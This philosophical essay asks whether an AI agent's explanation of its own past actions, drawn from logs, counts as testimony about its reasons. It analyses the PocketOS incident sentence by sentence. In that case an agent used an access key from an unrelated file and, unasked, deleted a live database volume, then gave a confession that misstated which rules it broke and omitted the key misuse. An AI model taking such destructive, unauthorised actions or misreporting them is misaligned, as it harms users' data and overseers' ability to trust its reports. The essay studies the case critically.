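People can assert something without vouching for it. Moran describes a student who repeats a lecturer's account of the causes of the American Civil War in an exam, although he doubts it. The teacher wants to know whether he understood the lectures and isn't relying on him for the history. Similarly, someone who leads a friend through a proof wants the friend to be convinced by steps the friend can check. Crane could likewise check the PocketOS agent's list of skipped safeguards, but when the agent said "I guessed", it was in effect asking Crane to take its word.

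Vouching for a reason doesn't show that the speaker knows it. Moran points out that a sincere assertion is only as accurate as the speaker's self-knowledge. His account explains why a son might take his mother's word about why she resigned, and why he could blame her if she had made it up, but it doesn't settle whether she is in a position to know.

### Knowing what one is doing

Elizabeth Anscombe gave an influential reason for thinking that people are in that position. In *Intention* (1957), she described intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. Someone who replies "I wasn't aware I was doing that" rejects the question, while someone who replies "For no particular reason" accepts it, though she has no reason to offer.

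Anscombe held that a person knows without observation what she is intentionally doing and why. A woman writing a resignation letter doesn't have to watch her hand to know what she is writing, or study her own behavior to know that she is trying to leave before the office closes.

Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys, to show how this knowledge differs from an observer's. The two lists may contain the same words. But if the shopper's list includes butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and crossing out "butter" wouldn't fix it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list.

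An agent's transcript can contain both kinds of list. If the agent writes that it plans to delete a staging volume before it runs the command, that reasoning is like the shopper's list, and if it then deletes the live database, it has departed from its plan. The log entry for the command is like the detective's list, which should match whatever happened.

Much less of Anscombe's claim applies to someone who has to look up her reason. Reading is a form of observation, so a woman who learns from her diary why she resigned doesn't know it in Anscombe's way, even though the diary is hers. Anscombe was mainly concerned with what people are doing, not with what they did years ago. The inclusion theory of privileged self-knowledge has a similar limit. Bernecker (2025) explains in *Remembering Memory* that it covers only a person's current thoughts. On this theory, a thought about another thought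 is guaranteed to be true because it contains that other thought, which is possible only while both are occurring.

Still, the entry may preserve what she knew without observation when she wrote it. An act is also easier to explain while it is part of something unfinished. If someone asks her during her notice period why she wrote the letter, she can answer from the aim she is still pursuing. A coding agent halfway through a job may explain an early step by the goal it is still working toward, if it has aims in the relevant sense. If the woman reads her old reason twelve years later and thinks it was a good one, she knows first-hand that she agrees with it now. Her agreement justifies the resignation but isn't evidence of why she resigned.

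### Whether memory is only a diary

Someone who remembers may also seem to be consulting a record, one inside her head. If so, all testimony about past reasons is second-hand. Barnett, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, calls this view of memory the diary model. On this model, a person who seems to remember something first becomes aware of that impression, then relies on whatever grounds she has for trusting such impressions. Barnett traces the model to Descartes and names Roderick Chisholm, Richard Feldman and John Pollock among its recent supporters.

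Barnett argues against this view with the story of a detective who concludes from his clues that Professor Plum committed a murder, and later tells the chief of police without recalling the clues. Years afterwards, when the detective has forgotten both the clues and the conclusion, he finds his diary and reads that it was Plum. The chief believed it was Plum because the detective told him. According to Barnett, the detective still believed it because of the clues when he spoke to the chief, although he wasn't thinking about them, since people's reasons for a belief don't change every time their attention moves. When he reads the diary, however, the detective is in the same position as the chief was. He has a new belief, and his reason for it is that the diary contains the claim.

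Memory therefore keeps a person's reasons for a belief, while a diary gives her a new reason, that her earlier self wrote something down. Barnett draws the line between memory and diary, where others might draw it between oneself and other people. He supports this with a case in which someone believed one thing for good reasons and another for bad ones, and recorded both conclusions in her diary without the reasons. She has since forgotten everything and now reads the two entries. If only her belief in the well-supported conclusion were justified, she would have to accept one entry and doubt the other with no reason to prefer either, which would be irrational. So the two beliefs must be equally justified, whatever her original reasons were.

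If she had never forgotten, the two beliefs could differ, because she would still have her bad reasons and could see that they were bad. Barnett also considers the reply that a diarist should be less entitled to believe her own careless entry than a stranger's careless claim, because the entry is her own fault. He answers that blame doesn't help her tell which entry was careless. Similarly, holding a company responsible for what its AI agent writes may lead it to keep better logs, but it doesn't help a person reading an existing log tell which lines are careless.

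Barnett's argument concerns reasons for belief, but a resignation is an action. A belief can last for years with the same reasons behind it, whereas the woman's resignation was over in an afternoon. Her knowledge of why she resigned can still last. If she knew her reason without observation at the time, and memory preserves that knowledge along with its basis, she can tell her son first-hand twelve years later, without having to infer her reason from the feeling of remembering it.

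This depends on how well memory preserves things. Frise (2017), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, describes the standard view that a justified belief retained in memory stays justified unless something counts against it. Frise calls this view an unchallenged orthodoxy, which is a little strong given Barnett's list of diary theorists. He raises three dilemmas for it, drawing partly on cognitive psychology. *Is Memory Preservation?* accepts that people may rely on what they remember without proving that their memory is reliable, but disputes Burge's picture of memory as a conduit. If people partly rebuild the past when they remember it, the woman may sincerely remember a reason that she only came to believe later.

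What she remembers also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* describes the common distinction between episodic memory, which represents an event from one's own past, and semantic memory, which holds facts. She may remember sitting at her desk and thinking the office was finished. Or, after telling the story at many dinners, she may remember only the fact that she left because of the closure. In the second case, she may be remembering her reason or her story about it, and she may not be able to tell which.

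A record can also work so much like memory that the two are hard to tell apart. Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, whose memory is failing and who relies on a notebook for facts such as a museum's address. They argued that he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up. Barnett is skeptical, but he accepts that if the notebook is part of Otto's mind, it keeps his reasons as well as his beliefs.

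A language model's context is more like memory than Otto's notebook is, because the model uses it to produce every token, without having to decide to open it. Following Barnett's reasoning, a defender of extended minds could say that an agent has kept its reasons if its original reasoning is still in context. A bare log pasted into a new session is more like the long-lost diary.

### One resignation, four diaries

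The case of the woman who quit twelve years ago illustrates these distinctions. In every version, she resigned because she believed the firm was about to close her office, and her son now asks her why she quit.

*She remembers.* She may open the diary to check the date, but she tells her son about the closure because she remembers believing in it, so she is testifying to her own motivating reason. On Dummett's account she passes on what she knew, on Lackey's her statement is reliable if her memory is, and on Moran's she gives an assurance that she can back.

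*She has forgotten, but she wrote the reason down.* Her diary entry reads, "They're closing this office, I'm sure of it. Handed in my notice." The woman of twelve years ago testifies to the reason, and her present self passes the testimony on, as the chief of police might pass on what the detective told him. It still counts as testimony about reasons because it traces back through the entry to the belief that moved her. But she can now vouch only for the diary, for example by saying that the handwriting is hers and that she had no cause to lie to herself. If she had written the entry to make a hasty decision look sensible, she would repeat that rationalization just as sincerely.

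*She has forgotten, and she recorded only the act.* In the original entry, her earlier self testifies to Dana's promotion and the notice, but not to any reason. The woman infers that she was disappointed, and nobody has testified to that. Her explanation might still be reliable if she knows her own temperament well, and Lackey could then count it as a source of knowledge. She would be more honest if she told him that she doesn't remember but was probably upset about Dana.

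*Someone forged the entry.* The woman's brother, who never liked Dana, wrote, "I refuse to work under Dana. Handed in my notice." The woman believes the entry and tells her son that she couldn't bear to work for Dana. She vouches in good faith for her brother's lie, and no one who knew her reason has passed it on. Even if her brother had happened to write the real reason, that the office was closing, her explanation would be true only by luck, like the Korsakoff patient's "Tuesday".

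Shoemaker (1970) identified a difference between memory and other evidence that explains why the forgery works. Someone who remembers John shouting that Johnson should be impeached may have mistaken another man for John. But if she accurately remembers shouting it herself, she can't be wrong about who shouted. Someone reading a diary, however, can understand every word and still be wrong about who wrote it. A model that continues a session another model began, or that reads a prefill, can make the same mistake.

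| Diary | Who testifies to the reason | What the woman can vouch for now |
|---|---|---|
| She remembers | She does | Her reason |
| Entry gives the reason | Her earlier self | The diary and her habits in keeping it |
| Entry gives only the act | Nobody | That she resigned, and that her explanation is a guess |
| Entry is forged | Nobody | Nothing in the entry, though she thinks otherwise |

### Refreshed and recorded recollection

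American courts treat a witness who remembers differently from one who can only vouch for a document. Rule 612 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers documents that a witness uses to refresh her memory. If a document revives her memory, she testifies from memory, and her testimony is the evidence. Someone else may have written the document, and it may be inaccurate. In 1946, Judge Learned Hand wrote in *United States v. Rappy* that anything may revive a memory, including a song, a scent or a false statement.

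A witness may only be repeating what she has just read. Rule 612 therefore generally entitles the opposing party to see a document she uses on the stand, question her about it, and put the relevant parts in evidence. The court can order the same for a document she read before testifying. An investigator questioning an agent needs similar access to everything in its context to tell whether the agent's account goes beyond the text it was reading.

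If the document doesn't revive the witness's memory, it may still be admitted as evidence under Rule 803(5), an exception to the usual ban on hearsay. The witness must once have known about the matter but no longer recall it well enough to testify fully and accurately. She must have made or adopted the record while the matter was fresh in her memory, and it must accurately reflect what she knew. A lawyer may then read it aloud to the jury, but only the opposing party may offer it as an exhibit.

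If the woman remembers the closure, she would testify as a refreshed witness. If she has forgotten but wrote the reason down, the rule for recorded recollection applies, and she could support the entry by explaining that she wrote in her diary every evening and didn't invent things. An entry that records only the act would be evidence only of the act. The forged entry would not qualify, because she neither made nor adopted it when the matter was fresh.

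A model would have difficulty supporting its record as that rule requires. A person who has forgotten a particular day can still remember how she usually keeps her diary, but a model in a new session has no memory of how carefully it usually writes notes. Someone else would have to test that, much as researchers used hints to test models' reasoning.

### Officers who watch the footage first

A police report describes what happened and gives the officer's reasons for acting. Body cameras can improve the account of events while damaging the account of the reasons. Both matter in court. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that judges must assess an officer's use of force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight.

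In 2014, the Police Executive Research Forum, an American policy organization made up mostly of police leaders, recommended letting officers watch their body-camera footage before making a statement. Upturn and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights argued instead, in *The Illusion of Accuracy* (2017), that officers should first write down what they remember, then watch the footage and add a supplement. In *To Watch or Not to Watch* (2021), the psychologist Annelies Vredeveldt and colleagues examine when reviewing footage improves police reports.

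Whether watching footage of a shooting improves an officer's report depends on what the report is for. Suppose an officer fires because he hears a shout and takes it for a threat. The footage shows the suspect's hand moving toward his waistband, which the officer hadn't noticed. If he watches it before writing his report, he may sincerely include the movement among his reasons for firing. The report would then describe the scene more completely but his motive less accurately, because the movement may help justify the shot but could not have prompted it. If the footage didn't capture the shout, he may also come to doubt what he heard.

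A reader can't identify these changes from the finished report, because the report matches the video. If the writer also gives an account before watching, a reader can compare the two versions and see which reasons he added only after watching. Reasons an agent writes before running a command serve the same purpose.

### Whether a model can testify

All of this assumes that the speaker can tell people things. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue in *AI Assertion* that current language models can't make assertions. In their view, an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and others must be able to sanction it when it breaks the norms of assertion. They allow that models trained for correctness may meet the first requirement, but think these models fail the second. Moran's account raises a similar doubt, since it is unclear what it would mean for a model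 to take responsibility for a claim when it keeps nothing from the conversation after the session ends.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the opposite view, that sophisticated language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents with beliefs, knowledge and intentions. If they are right, a model can tell a user something in the ordinary sense. Lackey's account could support the same conclusion with a weaker claim, since she doesn't require speakers to believe what they say. But a defender of this argument would still have to explain why a model's output counts as telling someone something and a thermometer's reading doesn't.

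Neither position on whether models can make assertions settles whether a particular explanation is testimony about reasons. People can testify, but the woman with the bare diary entry has no testimony to give about why she resigned. Likewise, a model that can make assertions may assert a reason it never had. Even if models can't make assertions, the reasoning an agent wrote before running a command is still evidence of what led to the command.

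## The argument that answers from logs are only rationalization

Suppose a model can make assertions, and an agent built on it reads a log and explains why it deleted a volume. A skeptic can accept that the agent has told the user something and still deny that it has told him its reason. The skeptic's argument has three premises:

1. The agent produces its answer after the act, from the record and general knowledge.
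2. An answer produced in this way does not depend on the reason that moved the agent.
3. Testimony about one's reasons requires that dependence.

On this argument, an answer drawn from logs is not testimony about the agent's reasons. The argument combines Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people explain themselves using shared theories with the mistake Shkolnikov calls deferred commitment.

The skeptic's concern is that the agent might give the same explanation whichever reason it acted on. Suppose two runs leave the same log, but the agent deleted the volume in one because it thought the volume was a test copy, and in the other because it thought nobody was using it. If the agent would explain both deletions in the same way, its answer doesn't depend on which reason it had. The log itself still depends on the agent's reason to some extent, because without a reason to delete the volume there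 might be no deletion to explain.

This can be put in symbols. Let *R* be the reason, *L* everything in the context when the user asks, *W* the model's weights and *A* the answer. The model computes the probability of each answer from *L* and *W* alone, so

P(*A* | *L*, *W*, *R*) = P(*A* | *L*, *W*)

The answer can therefore contain no more information about the reason than the context and the weights do. This is true of every answer a model gives, including accurate ones, so the argument depends on how much of the reason *L* and *W* preserve.

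### Recomputing the earlier state

If the model that produced a command reads the complete transcript, including its reasoning, it recomputes the intermediate values from which it produced the command. Its answer can draw on those values as well as on the text, which makes the record different from a person's diary, the comparison Premise 1 suggests. It would be odd to call an explanation testimony when the software had kept those values from an ongoing session but rationalization when the model had recomputed them.

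The skeptic can reply that a model can have a state without being able to report it. If the woman who resigned could relive that afternoon with every thought in its original order, she would still have to pick out the thought that made her resign. Lindsey's test with planted words suggests that a model's earlier activations can affect whether it says it meant a word, but models have been poor at naming what such activations contain. So premise 1 is incomplete when the model has a full transcript, but that doesn't show that the agent's answer is right. If the software has removed the reasoning from the transcript, the model computes different values and premise 1 is true.

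### When the reason is in the record

Suppose the agent wrote, just before its command, "This volume belongs to staging, so I can delete it." When the user asks why it deleted the volume, it answers that it thought the volume was part of staging. If it had written that nobody was using the volume, it would probably have answered differently. So its answer depends on what it wrote earlier. If those words guided the command, the answer also depends on the reason for the command, and premise 2 is false.

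The agent's written reasoning may not have guided the command. Models sometimes follow a hint that their reasoning never mentions, and sometimes settle on an answer before they start to reason. An investigator could test this by replacing "belongs to staging" with "holds live customer data" in the agent's reasoning and letting the model continue from there a hundred times. If it still deletes the volume in nearly every run, its belief about staging probably made little difference. If it stops and asks the user instead, the belief probably mattered. The test isn't conclusive, because the agent may have had two sufficient reasons, and removing one would then change nothing.

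Many logs state no reason but contain traces of one. If an agent lists every volume in the staging environment before deleting one, it has probably considered which environment the volume belongs to. The agent can later use this trace to explain the deletion, and so can an investigator. Premise 2 is too strong for such a log, but the agent is still inferring its reason from clues, as Barnett's detective inferred who the murderer was.

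### Reconstructed memory

One objection to premise 3 is that people couldn't meet its requirement either. Bortolotti quotes the psychologist Thalia Wheatley, who writes that the healthy brain is not "a veridical recorder of events" but fills in gaps and produces false explanations from theories supplied by the person's culture. If people rebuild the past whenever they remember it, requiring their answers to depend on their original reasons may seem to rule out nearly all human testimony.

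However, a rebuilt memory can still depend on what happened, just as a restored fresco depends on the paint that survived. Premise 3 requires only that the woman would have given a different answer if she had resigned for a different reason, so her memory need not be an exact copy. When nothing of the original reason survives, as when a person praises a feature that only the wrong photograph has, that person's explanation fails the requirement too. The objection is a reason to trust people's explanations less, but it doesn't make an agent's explanation from a bare log any better. It does count against holding agents to a stricter standard than people. An agent whose reasoning is still in its context has the exact words it wrote, which people rarely have.

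Lackey thinks reliable statements are enough for testimony, so someone who follows her could reject premise 3. This is partly a disagreement about the word "testimony", but an investigator still needs to know which kind of answer he has, because an agent that is usually right about why it deletes files may be wrong about the one strange deletion he is investigating.

### Whether anything first-personal remains

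The skeptic can accept that recorded reasoning preserves a reason and still ask why anyone should question the agent about it. If the reason is in the record, any competent reader can report it, including the user or a rival company's model. If it isn't, the agent seems to have no more evidence than they do. The skeptic concludes that in both cases the agent's use of "I" adds nothing to its answer.

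The reasoning the agent wrote before it acted is still the best evidence of its reason for acting. But this reply means that when it repeats that reasoning later, the agent has the same standing as the police chief repeating what the detective told him.

A defender can answer that the skeptic overlooks the weights, *W*, which led to the original reason and also produce the explanation. An outsider doesn't have them. Suppose a man has forgotten why he took the long road home last spring. His friend has to guess. But when the man looks at the map, he notices that he is drawn to the stretch along the river, and that is probably why he went that way. A model may simulate itself better than anyone else can, because it can respond to the same situation with the same dispositions.

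*Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* (Strijbos and de Bruin, 2015) describes a theory that people understand each other by simulating the beliefs and desires they would have in the other person's place. A model that simulates its earlier self would do the same with an unusually similar target. The experiments with closely related models suggest that similarity is what helps, so the simulator needn't be the model that acted.

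Simulation also tells the investigator what a model tends to do, which may differ from what it did on one occasion. Suppose a model deletes a volume in 100 runs that leave identical bare logs. In 70 runs its reason was that the volume belonged to staging, and in 30 that nobody was using it. Suppose it later explains each log by simulating itself perfectly, so that it gives the two reasons in the same proportions. Its answers match the real reasons in

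0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

of the runs, or 58 percent. An outsider choosing between the two reasons by tossing a coin would be right 50 percent of the time. One who knew that the first reason was more common and always gave it would be right 70 percent of the time. In the 30 less common cases the model would be right only nine times, and nothing in its answers would show which nine.

Even this example favors the model by assuming that reading about the disaster doesn't affect the simulation. In practice, the log includes the lost database and the owner's question, and both change the model's state. An investigator can avoid this by cutting the transcript just before the deletion and running the model from that point many times, recording what it does and what reasons it writes down. The investigator would then be testing the model instead of asking it to remember, and wouldn't need its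 later explanation.

### Learning from one's own behavior

Other defenses of after-the-fact explanation don't claim that it reports earlier reasons. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, defines rationalization as concocting the beliefs and desires that would have made a past action rational. People then often adopt those beliefs and desires. In one experiment he cites, researchers tricked people into thinking they had unconsciously chosen one of two vacation destinations, such as Thailand or Greece. Those who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it more. Other studies found that people think a lottery ticket is more likely to win once they have bought it.

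Cushman, a psychologist, argues that people evolved to rationalize because reasoning is only one influence on behavior. Instinct, habit and social norms also guide people, often usefully, without going through their beliefs and desires. A crawling infant pulls back from a high edge by instinct. If she then concludes that she pulled back because she believed heights were dangerous, she is wrong about the cause, but she has learned something true about heights that she can use when she reasons about ladders.

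This benefit depends on where the action came from. Cushman imagines someone who wants cookies and believes they are in the kitchen, but walks into the living room by mistake. If she rationalizes this by deciding that she didn't want cookies or that they are in the living room, her desires or beliefs become wrong too. Rationalization is useful overall only if enough of people's unreasoned behavior is well adapted. The theory also implies that people who rationalize more should plan better afterwards, other things being equal, which researchers could test.

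Cushman writes about people, but some of this could apply to an agent. Suppose training has given an agent the habit of copying a file before editing it, and the agent has never recorded why. If a user asks, it may answer that edits can go wrong and copies take little time or space. That is a good rule whether or not the agent thought of it before making any copies. But an agent that deleted a live database and inferred that the data must have been disposable would be like the person looking for cookies in the living room.

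None of this helps someone who wants to know why the agent acted. On Cushman's account, the infant is "imputing false mental states to an instinctual action". He distinguishes his view from Bem's, in which people look at their behavior to find out what caused it. In Cushman's theory the beliefs and desires didn't exist before, so a person who reports them as her earlier reasons makes the mistake the skeptic describes.

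### Reasons as commitments

Some philosophers think that stating one's reason is more like making a commitment than giving a report. Strijbos and de Bruin trace this view to Moran's work on self-knowledge. For Moran, a person asked whether she believes it will rain answers by considering whether it will rain, not by looking inward for a belief. She has authority over her belief because what she thinks is up to her. He contrasts this with speaking as an "expert witness to a realm of psychological facts".

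Strijbos and de Bruin object that making up one's mind isn't always enough. A father may conclude, sincerely and for good reasons, that time with his children matters more than promotion, but keep working late. After he has repeated this conclusion several times, his spouse stops listening and wants him to change his habits. Strijbos and de Bruin prefer Victoria McGeer's view that people earn authority over what they say about themselves by living up to it, which they can do with reminders, changes to their surroundings or help from friends.

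Strijbos and de Bruin (2015) apply this to confabulation by imagining a shopper in Nisbett and Wilson's study. The shopper, called Josephine in de Bruin and Strijbos's later paper *Does Confabulation Pose a Threat to First-Person Authority?* (2019), picks the rightmost stockings because of their position but says she prefers their knitting pattern. Afterwards she buys only that pattern and recommends it to her friends. In the 2015 paper, Strijbos and de Bruin say that she has made her statement true ever since, and consider whether she might already have had the preference during the experiment.

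The 2019 paper is more careful, granting that forward-looking considerations can't "miraculously make a false backward-looking claim true". Josephine has no authority over the claim that she chose the stockings for their pattern, but she can earn authority over later statements that she likes the pattern. She could also change her explanation instead, by repeating the experiment and attributing her choice to position.

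That concession settles the question of testimony. Josephine's years of loyal shopping show that she likes the pattern now, but not why she reached for the rightmost pair. De Bruin and Strijbos also doubt whether Bortolotti's Sylvia, who chose her stockings because she thought they were the brightest, should have full authority if she doesn't act on that belief later. Their doubt makes sense if authority means that others can rely on someone in future. But Sylvia's explanation of her choice would still be right if she never bought bright stockings again.

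### Why a bad explanation may be better than none

Bortolotti defends confabulation because it can benefit the speaker. People who give reasons for their choices see themselves as competent and fairly consistent, which helps them persist with their goals. In one study she cites, graduate job seekers who played down how much their preferences had changed felt better about their prospects and were more likely to get desirable offers. Giving an explanation also lets other people challenge it. If a company director says she hired Tim because he had more experience than Arya, a colleague can check their applications and tell her that he didn't.

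Bortolotti accepts that being wrong about one's own choices is still a drawback despite these benefits. She also considers whether people would do better to say "I don't know". If the listener takes this to mean that there is an answer the speaker doesn't have, she thinks it invites discussion at least as well as a confabulation does. If the listener takes it to mean that the choice was random, it may end the conversation.

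The benefits to a speaker's self-image may not apply to a coding agent, and a developer has little reason to protect them. The opportunity for correction does apply, but only to claims that someone can check. If an agent says it mistook a live volume for a staging one and deleted it, its developers may label their volumes more clearly, which won't fix the problem if the agent would have deleted the volume whatever the label. It would be more useful for the agent to say that its log doesn't show why it chose the command, since the developers could then keep looking for the reason.

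### Whether a promise binds an agent that forgets

People often take a chatbot's apology as reflection on a past act and a promise to do better. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes a test of this. The writer told ChatGPT that it had urged a startup to hire a giraffe as its chief executive a month earlier. That conversation never happened, so an apology for the advice can't be based on any memory of it.

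On McGeer's account, an apology depends more on what the agent can do afterward than on whether it remembers what it did. Within a session, the agent may be able to live up to its apology. If it writes that it will ask before deleting anything, those words stay in its context and can influence its next commands. When the session ends, the promise has no further effect unless a person or software saves it. Other sessions running on the same weights at the same time never receive it.

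Strijbos and de Bruin say something similar about patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who can't live up to the reasons they invent. In their view, part of the disorder is that these patients don't keep journals or ask others to help them remember. By that standard, an agent that uses a memory file to record that it must confirm deletions is doing better than the patients. The file would be an aid of the kind McGeer allows.

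Two things weaken the comparison. First, the PocketOS agent already had a rule against destructive commands in its context when it deleted the volume, so another written rule wouldn't guarantee anything. Second, the note works like a posted workplace rule. If the toolmaker replaces the model, the new model will read the same note and be just as bound by it, although that model never deleted anything.

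### The PocketOS statement, sentence by sentence

The PocketOS agent's reply contains several kinds of claims, and the skeptic's argument affects some more than others. The table follows the wording in Business Today, which includes the reply's opening line and closing list, and it splits sentences that make two claims.

| What the agent wrote, in order | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| Quoted a rule: never guess | Rule in the context |
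| That is exactly what it did | Motive or state of mind |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Motive or state of mind |
| It didn't verify this | Omission the log implies |
| It didn't check whether environments shared the volume's ID | Omission the log implies |
| It didn't read Railway's documentation first | Omission the log implies |
| Quoted a rule against destructive git commands | Rule in the context |
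| Deleting a database volume is far worse than a force push | Judgment |
| Crane never asked it to delete anything | Fact the log shows |
| It decided on its own to "fix" the credential mismatch | Motive or state of mind |
| It should have asked, or found a safer solution | Judgment |
| It violated every principle it was given | Judgment |
| It guessed instead of verifying | Motive or state of mind |
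| It ran a destructive action without being asked | Fact the log shows |
| It didn't understand what it was doing | Motive or state of mind |
| It didn't read Railway's documentation | Omission the log implies |

A careful programmer with the log and the rules could have written the eleven claims that aren't about the agent's state of mind.

The omissions are slightly harder to confirm than they look. Someone can search a complete log for a command that opens Railway's documentation and find none. But the agent could have skipped countless other things, and it listed those that would have prevented the loss. Those were easy to choose after the loss, so the list is poor evidence that the agent had these checks in mind and ignored them.

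The agent's judgments are partly wrong. It called the deletion irreversible, but Railway recovered the data. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that the agent admitted to violating all its safety rules. But the second rule the agent quoted covers git commands, and the agent used Railway's API. The deletion plainly went against that rule's purpose, as the agent's comparison with a force push suggests, but it didn't break the rule as written.

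The reply also omits the agent's use of an access key from an unrelated file, a step that the log should show. The deletion depended on that step, and Crane's account emphasizes it. A reply can therefore seem to admit everything and still omit plain facts.

The remaining five claims are about the agent's state of mind. The best supported is that it deleted the volume to fix the credential mismatch, since the deletion came after it ran into the mismatch. That inference is reasonable, but any reader would make it from the same order of events, so the agent has no special authority over it.

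The claim that the agent guessed has less support. The deletion command that Crane printed contains a volume's identifier and nothing about environments. The agent may have wondered whether the deletion would reach the live system and assumed that it wouldn't, or it may never have considered it. "I guessed" describes only the first case. In the second, the accurate answer would have been that it didn't think about other environments.

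The agent's claim that it didn't understand what it was doing is consistent with it having guessed, because it could have known that it was deleting a volume without knowing that the volume held live data. But this claim, too, is what anyone would conclude from the outcome. In Crane's published account, nothing written before the deletion supports any of the three claims about guessing.
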